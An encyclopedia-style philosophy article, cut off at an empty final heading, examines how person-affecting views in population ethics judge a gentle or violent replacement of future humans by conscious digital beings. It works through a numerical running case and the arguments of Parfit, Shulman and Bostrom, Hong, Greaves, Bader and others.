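# Person-affecting views and the replacement of future humans by digital beings

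## The replacement question and the case used to test it

Population ethics studies choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. On person-affecting views, one family of positions in this field, the moral importance of well-being lies in how particular individuals fare, so what is bad must be bad for someone. Their best-known rival is total utilitarianism, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Total utilitarians therefore think that creating a happy person is the same kind of improvement as making an existing person happier, which people with person-affecting views usually deny.

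The prospect of conscious machines provides an unusual test of these views. Suppose that everyone now alive lives out a full life, but people stop having children and the next generation consists of digital beings. These are conscious individuals running on computers, and each is a person with its own well-being. Bringing this about seems to wrong nobody, so person-affecting views seem to provide no basis for an objection. The people now alive get their full lives, the digital beings may have lives far better than any human's, and the humans who would otherwise have come next never exist, so they lose nothing.

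Some technologists welcome such a future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and a researcher from a major AI company said he would accept a future in which no humans survived. Among philosophers, Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives, and Frank Hong has looked for a theory of value on which this replacement would make the world worse.

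### Gentle and violent replacement

In a gentle replacement, humans die out because they stop having children. Nobody kills them, and digital beings come afterwards. In a violent replacement, someone or something kills the existing humans, and digital beings take their place.

Violent replacement is easy to condemn on a person-affecting view because each victim loses the rest of a life that was worth living. People who believe in moral rights would also condemn it, because each victim had a right not to be killed. Neither objection applies to gentle replacement, in which no one is killed, so if it is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

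Both kinds of replacement also differ from a future in which humans and digital beings live side by side and compete. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) deals mostly with that future. In one of its examples, digital minds multiply quickly and have the same claim to a universal basic income as humans. An equal payment then has to shrink towards what a digital mind needs to stay alive, which may be too little for a human. The worry goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, an imaginary being that gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

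Gentle replacement involves no such sacrifice, because no human is left to want the world's resources by the time the digital beings have them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications introduced by person-affecting principles disappear once digital beings exist, because those beings are then existing individuals too. The replacement question arises earlier, when people can still decide whom to create.

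### Existing, future and merely possible people

Existing people are those alive when someone makes the choice. Future people are not alive yet but will be. Merely possible people never live, but would have if the choice had gone the other way.

Whether someone counts as a future person or a merely possible one can depend on the choice itself. If humanity goes on having children, the next generation of humans are future people and the digital beings are merely possible. If gentle replacement happens, the reverse is true. At the moment of choice neither group exists and neither is certain to, so the digital beings would not be taking the place of humans who were already bound to exist.

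The usual introduction to the person-affecting idea is a slogan that the philosopher Jan Narveson coined in 1973: we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on raising 1,000 existing people from a well-being level of 60 to 80, or on a programme that leads to 250 extra births, with each new person at level 80. Both options add 20,000 units of well-being, so a total utilitarian has no preference between them. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan favours the 1,000 existing people, because they will be worse off if they don't get the money, whereas nobody is worse off for not having been born.

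The slogan is appealing partly because it fits ordinary thinking about having children. A couple who decide not to have a child have not let that child down, even if the child would have been happy. The slogan also avoids treating people as mere containers for well-being.

Shulman and Bostrom give Narveson's slogan in a slightly different form, in which morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". This version describes what morality is concerned with. The version with the word "neutral" also suggests that adding a life makes things neither better nor worse, a claim that has awkward consequences of its own. Their use of the slogan is also ambiguous. They consider someone who holds both that our duties are only to existing people and that we have no moral reason to create additional ones. A person could accept the second claim without the first, seeing no reason to create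 anybody but still thinking that whoever does come to exist later has a claim to be treated well.

The difference affects how hard the view is to accept. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting approach leaves no moral reason to reduce the harm that climate change will do to future generations, and they expect most people to reject it on that ground. If the view limits all duties to people already alive, this follows immediately. If it only denies that there is reason to create people, the objection also needs an account of how climate policy affects who will be born.

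Shulman and Bostrom mention Narveson's slogan as a way of denying that anyone has a duty to create vast numbers of happy digital minds. The slogan does support that denial, but future humans are also happy people whom someone would have to create, so by the same reasoning no one has a duty to create the next human generation. Anyone who uses the slogan to defend humanity against digital beings therefore gives up one of the most natural reasons for wanting more humans.

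### Better outcomes and right acts

"Better" and "worse" apply to outcomes, while "right" and "wrong" apply to actions. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others may produce a better outcome and still act wrongly. Similarly, someone could think that a violent replacement would lead to a better world but that it would be wrong to carry it out.

Person-affecting claims can be about outcomes or acts. One might hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, or that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. Whom gentle replacement would wrong is a question about acts. Even if it would wrong nobody, it doesn't follow that it is no worse than a human future, since a world could be worse without anybody having a complaint about it. Concluding that it is no worse also requires a person-affecting principle about outcomes, and much of the dispute is about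 whether any such principle is true. A moral theory might also forbid gentle replacement for reasons unrelated to well-being, such as a promise or a duty to one's ancestors.

### Levels of well-being

Outcomes are easier to compare if each person is given a lifetime well-being level, a number for how well their life as a whole goes for them. A life above zero is worth living, a life below zero is bad enough that it is not, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Someone at zero has still lived a life, one whose good and bad parts balance out, unlike a merely possible person, who never exists.

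The choice of unit is arbitrary. Level 80 stands for a good human life, which can be thought of as 80 good years. A being at level 8,000 then has the equivalent of 8,000 good years, and one at level 1 has a single good year, or a much longer life that is barely worth living. Using these numbers requires the substantial assumption that human and digital well-being can be measured on one scale. Shulman and Bostrom encounter a similar difficulty with the strength of preferences. In the standard mathematical treatment, the strength of a preference has meaning only in relation to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two agents requires extra structure to put them on a common scale.

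### Why digital beings might live better on less

Shulman and Bostrom use the name "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this from having a higher moral status than humans, which would make an equally strong interest count for more. The replacement question requires only that digital beings be super-beneficiaries.

They list nine ways in which digital minds might achieve it. Three of these mainly affect how many minds, and of what size, a given stock of resources can support:

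- Software is quick to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow within a fraction of a human lifetime by as much as a human population grows in several centuries.
- Digital minds would probably be cheap to maintain, since they need no food or housing and do not get ill. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is Shulman and Bostrom's own illustration, the digital minds would get 120 times as many years of life from it.
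- Minds could be built at whatever size yields the most well-being for the cost, and it would be a coincidence if that size were the human one. If well-being grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, the largest total comes from huge numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the largest total comes from a few giant ones.

The other six concern how much well-being each mind gets. Speed is the easiest to quantify. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital being would live through 8,000 subjective years in eight calendar years.

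Digital minds might also spend more of their time in pleasure, without the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, and they might feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. The argument for greater intensity is evolutionary. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing again, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers designing digital minds would not be under this evolutionary pressure.

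The remaining three ways depend more on what well-being is. If it is getting what one wants, designers could give digital minds wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a certain red button at least once. They could perhaps also give them extremely strong wants. If well-being consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have these to a greater degree than people can.

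Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts a particular route, such as superhuman bliss. It is much weaker against someone who doubts that a computer could have well-being at all, because that doubt applies to all nine routes. Shulman and Bostrom assume in a footnote that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and they acknowledge that assumptions about machine consciousness are controversial.

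### The running case

The table gives four outcomes and two variants. All the numbers are stipulations, not forecasts. In every row the existing people are the same 8 billion humans.

| Outcome | Level of the 8 billion existing people | Who comes afterwards | Total well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Future | 80 | 10 billion humans at 80 | 1.44 trillion |
| Gentle Replacement | 80 | 100 billion digital beings at 8,000 | 800.64 trillion |
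| Violent Replacement | 40 | The same 100 billion digital beings at 8,000 | 800.32 trillion |
| Empty Ending | 80 | No one | 0.64 trillion |
| Sweetened Replacement (variant) | 81 | The same 100 billion digital beings at 8,000 | 800.65 trillion |
| Crowded Replacement (variant) | 80 | 10 trillion digital beings at 1 | 10.64 trillion |

The ratio between the future humans and the digital beings in Gentle Replacement comes from Frank Hong, who supposes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten digital lives, each with a hundred times as much well-being. On this assumption, the resources for 10 billion humans at well-being level 80 could support 100 billion digital beings at level 8,000, with 1,000 times the total well-being.

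The digital beings are conscious persons by stipulation. If the machines people actually built were not conscious, nobody would enjoy the level of 8,000, and what looked like Gentle Replacement would be Empty Ending. The digital beings are also new and distinct individuals. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a second person or the same person running twice, and the case avoids this question by stipulating 100 billion different people. None of them is a living human who has moved to a computer. A person who survived such a move would count among the existing 8 billion.

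Giving existing people exactly 80 in both Human Future and Gentle Replacement is another simplification. Many people want children or care about what happens after their death, so the end of the human line could well make their lives worse. Holding their level fixed makes it possible to ask whether anything counts against replacement when the living lose nothing. Sweetened Replacement gives each of them one extra unit, to test whether a tiny gain for the living is enough to decide the matter. In Violent Replacement, their level falls to 40 because they die early.

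A total utilitarian ranks all the replacements, including Crowded Replacement, above Human Future. Violent Replacement involves killing 8 billion people, yet it has only 0.04% less total well-being than Gentle Replacement and over 550 times as much as Human Future. Average well-being is 80 in Human Future, about 7,400 in Gentle Replacement and just over 1 in Crowded Replacement, so ranking by the average puts Gentle Replacement above Human Future and Crowded Replacement below it. The average is also 80 in Empty Ending, which makes a future with 10 billion more good human lives no better than a future with none. Neither ranking depends on whose well-being it is. The column for existing people has the same entry for Human Future, Gentle Replacement, Empty Ending and Crowded Replacement.

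The table deliberately omits mixed futures. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. They estimate that this would be about 99.99% as good as full replacement to a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it would be perhaps 90% or more as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger. If such a compromise is available and can be made to last, no one may ever have to choose between Human Future and Gentle Replacement. But it is a compromise between people who already disagree about which of the two is worse, and it leaves open whether those who prefer Human Future have a good reason to.

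## Narrow person-affecting principles and whom they count

The philosopher Derek Parfit opened his last paper with a case much like Empty Ending. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, supposes that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they have died human history is over. Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than a future with more people in it. But he notes that someone could believe that most lives are worth living and still deny this, by accepting two principles:

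- **Strong Narrow Telic Principle:** one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one.
- **Strong Narrow Deontic Principle:** an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

The telic principle concerns outcomes and the deontic principle concerns acts. Parfit also states a milder principle about outcomes, which leaves room for other considerations:

- **Weak Narrow Principle:** one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it would be worse for people.

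Each principle needs an account of when an outcome is worse *for* someone. The usual assumption is that never existing is not worse for anyone. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, presents John Broome's argument for this assumption. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. On this assumption, someone who exists in only one of two outcomes does not affect the comparison between them.

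Arrhenius also describes a way to resist the argument, which is to say that an outcome is better for a person if a guardian angel who considers only that person's well-being would choose it. The 100 billion angels of possible digital beings would choose Gentle Replacement, and the 10 billion angels of possible future humans would choose Human Future. On these terms, even a total utilitarian could agree that what is bad must be bad for someone. The narrow principles have distinctive results only if existing is not better for a person than never existing.

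### Verdicts on the running case

To apply the telic principle to two outcomes, one compares the levels of the people who exist in both and ignores everyone else. The 8 billion people now alive are at level 80 in both Gentle Replacement and Human Future. Neither outcome is therefore worse for anyone, so neither can be worse than the other.

The telic principle can rule out that an outcome is worse, but it can't establish that one is. In Violent Replacement, the 8 billion people are at 40 instead of 80, so that outcome could be worse than Human Future. Showing that it is worse requires a second principle. Arrhenius adds a dominance clause, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Human Future is better for the 8 billion people and worse for no one, so the clause implies that Violent Replacement is worse.

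The table covers all fifteen pairs. It assumes that the 10 trillion digital beings in Crowded Replacement are different individuals from the 100 billion in the other replacements.

| Outcomes compared | Levels of the people who exist in both | Verdict with the dominance clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent Replacement and Human Future | 8 billion humans at 40 or 80 | Violent Replacement is worse |
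| Gentle Replacement and Human Future | 8 billion humans at 80 in both | Neither is worse |
| Sweetened Replacement and Human Future | 8 billion humans at 81 or 80 | Human Future is worse |
| Empty Ending or Crowded Replacement, against Human Future, Gentle Replacement or each other | 8 billion humans at 80 in both | Neither is worse |
| Violent Replacement, against Empty Ending or Crowded Replacement | 8 billion humans at 40 or 80 | Violent Replacement is worse |
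| Sweetened Replacement, against Empty Ending or Crowded Replacement | 8 billion humans at 81 or 80 | Sweetened Replacement is better |
| Violent, Gentle and Sweetened Replacement, against one another | 8 billion humans at 40, 80 or 81, and 100 billion digital beings at 8,000 throughout | Sweetened is best and Violent is worst |

Under the narrow principle, Sweetened Replacement is better than Human Future because each living person gains one unit of well-being, or 8 billion units in all. The 800 billion units that future humans would have had, a hundred times as much, don't count, and neither does the digital beings' well-being. Human Future would also be worse than an outcome in which the 8 billion living people were at 81 and nobody came after them, so the principle leads to the conclusion that Parfit rejects in his thousand-year case.

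The deontic principle gives weaker results. In a choice between Human Future and Gentle Replacement, neither option can be wrong. If Sweetened Replacement is available, choosing it cannot be wrong, but having children would leave each living person one unit worse off, so the principle no longer guarantees that having children is permissible. It may still be permissible, since people might be free to turn down such a small benefit.

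The Weak Narrow Principle implies that Violent Replacement is in one way worse than Human Future. Which is worse overall depends on the rest of one's moral theory. Suppose the rest is a concern for total well-being. The living lose 320 billion units in Violent Replacement, but the lives that come afterwards contain 799.2 trillion more units than those in Human Future. Violent Replacement would therefore be worse overall only if a unit lost by a living person counted more than about 2,500 times as much as a unit in a new life. In Gentle Replacement the living lose nothing, so the outcome with the larger total is better, however much weight the theory gives to losses by the living.

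### Resisting the one-unit verdict

Parfit tests a similar trade-off with three people. Jack will live to either 70 or 71. If he lives to 70, Jane will also exist and live to 80. If he lives to 71, Sally will exist instead of Jane and live to 60. Only Jack exists in both outcomes, so the narrow principles favour his extra year. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better, because the twenty additional years matter more than Jack's one.

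Parfit allows that if Jack is already 70 and about to die, we may have a duty to save him. He thinks this would be a duty to do something that makes the outcome worse, like the duty to save one's own children instead of a larger number of strangers. Similarly, the living might be entitled to their extra unit even if their having it doesn't make the world better. But Parfit warns that if each generation took such benefits at its successors' expense, the quality of life could keep falling until the generations had together wrecked the Earth.

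Another response is to restrict the dominance clause to outcomes that contain exactly the same people. Sweetened Replacement would then no longer rank above Human Future. But Violent Replacement and Human Future also contain different people, so Violent Replacement would no longer be worse, and one could condemn the killing only as a wrong act. Arrhenius raises a different objection to the restriction. He compares a world where a vast number of people suffer horribly with a world where those same people, plus one extra person, have excellent lives. The extra person prevents the restricted clause from ranking the second world higher. The clause could instead stop applying only when there are enough extra people, but Arrhenius knows of no credible account of why their number should matter in this way.

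Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a more permissive option. On "hard" person-affecting views, it is wrong to create good lives if doing so harms people who would exist anyway. On "soft" views, it can be permissible if the new lives are good enough, though it is never required. A soft view could let the living give up their extra unit and have children. But it might also permit Violent Replacement, in which the living lose 40 units each and are followed by 100 billion lives at 8,000 units each. Defenders of the soft view would need to rely on rights to rule that out.

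### Replacing one future population with another

The philosopher David Boonin keeps the deontic principle and gives up the telic one. According to Parfit, Boonin accepts that some choices make things go much worse without being worse for anyone, but denies that such choices are wrong. One of his comparisons is with a rich person who doesn't send the small sum that would save a distant child. This leaves the world worse, but most of us would not call it wrong. On Boonin's view, Gentle Replacement would be permissible even if it were a far worse outcome than Human Future.

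Parfit replies that the charity example brings in a cost to the giver, which is a separate issue. The clearest test is a choice in which one act makes things go much worse, while the alternative is worse for no one, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. Parfit thinks it is wrong to choose the worse outcome there. This reply doesn't necessarily support continuing humanity. If a total utilitarian is right that Gentle Replacement is the much better outcome, and it has no other moral flaw, then Parfit's reply implies that having children is wrong. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that Boonin's defence would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living when one could have created someone else with a very good life.

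The telic principle has a similar problem. In what Arrhenius calls the Bliss or Hell Case, the present generation's choice does not affect its own well-being, but it determines whether one set of future people have excellent lives or a different set have hellish ones. Suppose the choice is between 100 billion digital beings at a well-being level of 8,000 and a different 100 billion at −8,000. If existence cannot be better or worse for a person than non-existence, neither outcome is worse for anyone, so the principle implies that neither outcome is worse.

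Many people with person-affecting views would respond by counting miserable new lives but not happy ones. As Arrhenius notes, Broome's argument doesn't support this. If non-existence can't be worse for someone because they would never have existed, it can't be better for them either. The response also doesn't help if the worse-off digital beings are at level 1 instead of −8,000, since the principle again implies that neither outcome is worse. So the narrow principles are indifferent between humans and digital beings only because they are indifferent between any two future populations whose members all have lives worth living, however much the quality of those lives differs. Parfit's cases of a mother choosing when to conceive and a society choosing an energy policy raise the same objection.

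Arrhenius thinks much of the person-affecting idea's wide appeal comes from the weaker claim that one outcome can be better than another only if they differ in something that is good or bad for people. This claim implies that more beautiful scenery alone can't make a world better, but a total utilitarian can accept it.

### Hong's sequence argument

According to a principle Frank Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, any population that includes a happy human would be better if that human were replaced by ten digital beings, each with a hundred times as much well-being, and everyone else stayed as they were.

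A series of such swaps leads from a human world to a digital one. Hong imagines 100 humans using all the universe's resources, with each swap replacing one human with ten digital beings. After 100 swaps, there are 1,000 digital beings and no humans. If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the fully digital world is better than the human world and every mixture along the way. In the running case, 10 billion swaps would turn the future generation of Human Future into that of Gentle Replacement, each adding 79,920 units of well-being.

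Each step is acceptable under most familiar theories that value only well-being. A swap raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarians, who think that well-being matters less the better off someone already is, might value each life at the square root of its level. A human at 80 then contributes about 9, and ten digital beings at 8,000 each contribute about 894 together, so the swap is still a large improvement. Hong points out that giving no weight to well-being above the highest human level wouldn't stop the argument either, because ten lives at that level are worth more than one.

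Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some threshold. They also accept the swaps, unless the threshold is higher than digital beings can reach, in which case they would favour extinction. The Weak Narrow Principle gives no reason against the swaps, because no swap is worse for anyone, so nothing offsets the gains in total and average well-being.

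Hong finds that, of the familiar theories he surveys, only strong person-affecting views block the argument. On these views, replacing one human with ten digital beings cannot be an improvement, since it is better for nobody. But it may not be a loss either, and the reverse swap would not be an improvement. As Hong says, the person-affecting theorist has no good reason to think it better to create a human than a digital being. Blocking the argument is therefore not enough for his purposes. This is partly why he develops his own theory, which gives weight to the welfare of groups.

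Even this limited protection disappears if each of the 10 billion swaps also raises every living person's level by one ten-billionth of a unit. Each swap is then better for 8 billion people and worse for no one, so it is an improvement under the dominance clause. The last swap produces Sweetened Replacement.

### People alive at the time of choice

The narrow principles compare outcomes in pairs and count whoever exists in both. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, discusses three views that instead count the well-being of a single group of people and ignore everyone else. Presentism counts only people who are alive at the time of choice, and Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of it. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. David Heyd has defended it, and Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically. Actualism, perhaps the most popular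 of the three, counts only people who do or will in fact exist.

For simplicity, suppose the value of an outcome is the total well-being of the people who count. A presentist choosing today counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Sweetened Replacement then scores 648 billion, Human Future, Gentle Replacement, Empty Ending and Crowded Replacement each score 640 billion, and Violent Replacement scores 320 billion. This is the same order as before.

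Some analyses count only the living, even if few philosophers defend presentism as a complete theory. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon people should develop AI far more capable than themselves, considering only the interests of those who already exist. He compares developing such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reports that in some versions of the model, launching at once is best even with a 95% chance of doom, and he is struck by the paper's single-minded focus on people alive today. In the post introducing the paper, Bostrom acknowledges this limitation and says that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include other important factors.

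Presentism's verdicts also change as new people come into existence. Suppose that engineers are about to switch on the first million digital beings. Living humans will have a welfare level of 80 whatever happens. The digital beings will each be at 7,999 if humanity goes on having children and at 8,000 if it stops. The day before the switch-on, none of the digital beings counts, so a presentist has no preference between the two futures. The day after, all of them count and the next generation of humans still doesn't. Ending the human line would now produce a total gain of one million units for the digital beings and no loss for anyone who counts. If the human children had come into existence first, they would have counted instead.

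Living humans' interests would also compete with those of digital beings who already exist. If we simply add up losses, then once there are 100 billion digital beings, saving each from a loss of one unit matters more than saving each of 8 billion humans from a loss of 12 units. A presentist who had no reason to create the digital beings could then have reason to make large sacrifices for them.

Parfit argues that the relative goodness of two outcomes cannot depend on when we compare them. A presentist might reply that presentism is about what people ought to do, which can change over time, so it doesn't imply that the same outcome is better on Monday and worse on Tuesday. However, people deciding today can foresee that their duties will change, and the plan that is best for those who count today may depend on someone acting wrongly tomorrow.

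### People who will exist whatever the choice

Necessitarians can count people who are not yet alive. If the only options were Gentle and Violent Replacement, the 100 billion digital beings would exist either way, so all of them would count from the start. If Human Future is also an option, they don't count, because their existence depends on the choice. Only the 8 billion living people exist in all six outcomes of the running case, so a necessitarian choosing among all six ranks the outcomes as a presentist does today.

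Greaves objects that adding an option can change how a necessitarian ranks two others. Suppose there are two ways to treat the same 100 billion digital beings. Good treatment gives each digital being 8,000 units of well-being and each living person 80, while bad treatment gives them 100 and 81. If these are the only options, the digital beings exist either way, so their well-being counts, and their loss of 790 trillion units from bad treatment far outweighs the living people's gain of 8 billion. If Human Future is added as a third option, the digital beings no longer exist in every outcome, so the necessitarian stops counting their well-being and ranks bad treatment best.

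Some philosophers think it can be a virtue for rankings to depend on the available options in this way. As Greaves explains, several proofs show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions, and some argue that the force of these proofs depends on assuming that other options don't affect how two outcomes compare. Parfit rejects such dependence for the goodness of outcomes, since saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anyone can do it, but he accepts it for acts. We may refuse to risk our lives to save a stranger, but if we take the risk and could save two strangers instead of one, it is wrong to save only one. This example gives the necessitarian limited support, because the additional option in it brings in someone else who needs help, whereas adding Human Future makes the necessitarian disregard beings who will exist and suffer the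 bad treatment if people choose it.

### People who will in fact exist

W. V. Quine held that the interests of future people matter if those people will actually exist, and that merely possible people have no interests to consider. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, lists several philosophers who have defended much the same restriction. A person-affecting view doesn't have to include this restriction. The first formulation of the person-affecting idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* requires that a worse future be bad for someone who exists in that future, but gives no special status to people in the actual future.

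The scores in the table below, in trillions of units, count only people who exist in what actually happens.

| What actually happens | Score of Human Future | Score of Gentle Replacement | Score of Violent Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Future | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gentle Replacement | 0.64 | 800.64 | 800.32 |
| Violent Replacement | 0.64 | 800.64 | 800.32 |

In a choice between Human Future and Gentle Replacement, whichever one people choose turns out to be better. They cannot use this ranking to decide, because they need to know what they will choose before they can work out the ranking. If the only options are Human Future and Violent Replacement, killing 8 billion people also turns out to be better if people do it, because the 100 billion digital beings become actual and their well-being counts.

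Miserable lives produce the opposite problem. Gustafsson describes Caspar Hare's example in which someone must create either Alice or Bob, each of whom would have a life worse than nothing. If Alice is created, her suffering counts and Bob's doesn't, so creating Bob would have been right, and vice versa.

Actualists can avoid the self-supporting verdicts by not treating someone's absence from an outcome as a loss, and instead comparing only the levels of actual people who exist in both outcomes. This restores the condemnation of Violent Replacement, but also the verdict that neither Human Future nor Gentle Replacement is worse. Hare also considers "weak actualism", which assesses each option by the people who would exist if one chose it, so the assessment does not depend on what one will actually do. But Gustafsson, citing Hare, says this view violates compelling principles about how obligation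 and permission are related.

Gustafsson's own objection involves two choices in a row and closely fits the creation of the first digital being. Suppose Alice is a living human and Bob is a digital being who does not yet exist. If you don't create Bob, Alice's level is 3. If you do, you must then either give Alice 2 and Bob 5 or give Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists, his interests count, so you would choose the first division because its total is 7 rather than 5. You know in advance that creating Bob would leave Alice at 2, so you don't create him, and she ends up at 3.

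Alice is then the only actual person, and so the only one who counts. But she would have been better off, at 4, if you had created Bob and chosen the other division. By following actualism at each step, you have made things worse for everyone who counts according to actualism.

Suppose you instead aim for the best plan available, whether or not you would carry it out. You then create Bob to get Alice to 4. But once he exists, his interests count, and you ought to choose the division that gives her 2, less than the 3 she would have had if you had never created him. Presentists face the same difficulty, because Bob does not exist at the first choice but does at the second.

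## Neutrality about creating good lives

The narrow principles imply that neither Human Future nor Gentle Replacement is worse than the other. But nobody who accepts the narrow telic principle can say that the two are equally good and that humanity could therefore pick either at random.

Suppose, adapting an example of Hong's, that one of the 100 billion digital beings in Gentle Replacement had a hundred times as much well-being, with no change for anyone else. This outcome, Improved Replacement, is better than Gentle Replacement, because the same people exist in both and it is better for one of them and worse for none. If Human Future were exactly as good as Gentle Replacement, it would have to be worse than Improved Replacement. But Human Future is not worse than Improved Replacement for anyone, since the living are at 80 in both and nobody else exists in both. The telic principle therefore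 implies that Human Future is not worse than Improved Replacement, so it cannot be exactly as good as Gentle Replacement.

The two outcomes must instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, but incomparable outcomes can stay incomparable even after a large improvement. Even if every digital being went from 8,000 to 800,000, the narrow principle still wouldn't rank replacement above Human Future. The argument also works without digital beings. If one member of the next human generation could be at 81 instead of 80, the same steps show that Human Future and Empty Ending aren't equally good either.

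### Bader's defence of incomparability

Ralf Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* gives a reason for accepting widespread incomparability. Impersonal utilitarianism holds that happiness matters because it makes the world better, whereas the person-affecting version holds that it matters because it is good for the person who has it. Bader thinks that impersonal utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness, even if they acknowledge that happiness is good for its owner. He compares them to someone who sees that a painting is beautiful but values it only for the money it is worth. The same objection applies to total utilitarians who favor Gentle Replacement because it would create more beings, each with more happiness.

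A person-affecting utilitarian could add new people's well-being to the total only if existing were better or worse for a person than never existing. Bader thinks this would require problematic metaphysical commitments. He concludes that the only acceptable kind of utilitarianism compares populations of the same size and treats populations of different sizes as incomparable.

That creates a serious problem in the running case. Counting everyone who ever lives from now on, there are 18 billion people in Human Future, 8 billion in Empty Ending and 108 billion in both Gentle and Violent Replacement. Violent Replacement is therefore worse than Gentle Replacement but incomparable with Human Future and with Empty Ending. So killing everyone now alive would not make the outcome worse than sparing them and leaving no successors, as long as at least one digital being came afterwards.

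Equal numbers produce a different problem. Suppose 10 billion digital beings at 8,000 replaced the next 10 billion humans. If equal size is enough to make populations comparable, replacement would be better by 79.2 trillion units. With one more digital being, the outcomes would be incomparable again. If comparable populations must also have the same members, bliss for one set of future people would be no better than hell for another, which was Arrhenius's objection to the telic principle. Notes for an Oxford class on person-affecting theories, *Week 3*, describe the general worry about this approach as "either inconsistency, or too much incomparability".

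### A range of neutral levels

A more modest proposal is that only some good lives are neutral. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) discusses a version that John Broome found strongly attractive but eventually gave up. Broome's "neutral range" covers the levels of well-being at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding people below the range makes the world worse, and adding people above it might make the world better.

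If there were only one neutral level, c, we could subtract c from each new person's welfare level, add up the results and get a definite ranking of any two outcomes. As Thornley points out, these critical-level views cannot account for the intuition that there is a range of neutral levels, or that populations of different sizes may be incomparable. A critical-range view accounts for both by calculating the total for every c in the range. One outcome is better than another if its total is higher for every c. If its total is higher for some values of c and lower for others, the two outcomes are incomparable.

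This construction also has some independent support. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) start with a theory of rational choice under risk that allows for incomparable options. They add some basic axioms and a condition linking what is better for society to individuals' prospects, and derive a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels.

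The living lose 320 billion units in Violent Replacement compared with Empty Ending, and each of the 100 billion new lives counts for 8,000 − c units. In billions of units, Violent Replacement's advantage over Empty Ending is therefore −320 + 100 × (8,000 − c). The table gives this figure and four others for three values of c.

| Difference in score, in billions of units | c = 0 | c = 100 | c = 10,000 |
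| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Future minus Empty Ending | 800 | −200 | −99,200 |
| Gentle Replacement minus Human Future | 799,200 | 790,200 | −100,800 |
| Violent Replacement minus Human Future | 798,880 | 789,880 | −101,120 |
| Violent Replacement minus Empty Ending | 799,680 | 789,680 | −200,320 |
| Gentle Replacement minus Violent Replacement | 320 | 320 | 320 |

If the neutral range runs from 0 to 10,000, the sign changes in every row except the last. Gentle Replacement and Human Future are then incomparable, as the neutral view is supposed to imply. But Violent Replacement is also incomparable with both Human Future and Empty Ending, so killing everyone and adding digital beings is not worse than sparing everyone.

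A narrower range makes things worse for humans. If it runs from 0 to 100, new human lives at 80 are still neutral, and Human Future and Empty Ending are still incomparable. But lives at 8,000 are far above the range, so Gentle Replacement and Violent Replacement are both better than Human Future.

Moving the bottom of the range doesn't help much. When c is 0, each outcome's score is its total well-being, so if the range includes 0, an outcome with more total well-being can never be worse than one with less. To make Violent Replacement worse than Empty Ending, the whole range would have to lie above 7,996.8. The next human generation would then make the world worse by at least 79 trillion units, even though all its members had good lives. Rabinowicz thinks even a range that starts a little above 0 is rather implausible, because some lives would then be good for the people living them but bad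 for the world.

The top of the range is likely to be vague, and one of Broome's objections rests on this. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a life at 8,000 is inside the range or above it. Then it is indeterminate whether Gentle Replacement is better than Empty Ending, but Empty Ending is definitely not better than Gentle Replacement. Broome thinks this is impossible, on the principle that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. He infers that no level is definitely neutral. Rabinowicz notes that Broome has long defended this principle but has gained few followers.

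### Greedy neutrality

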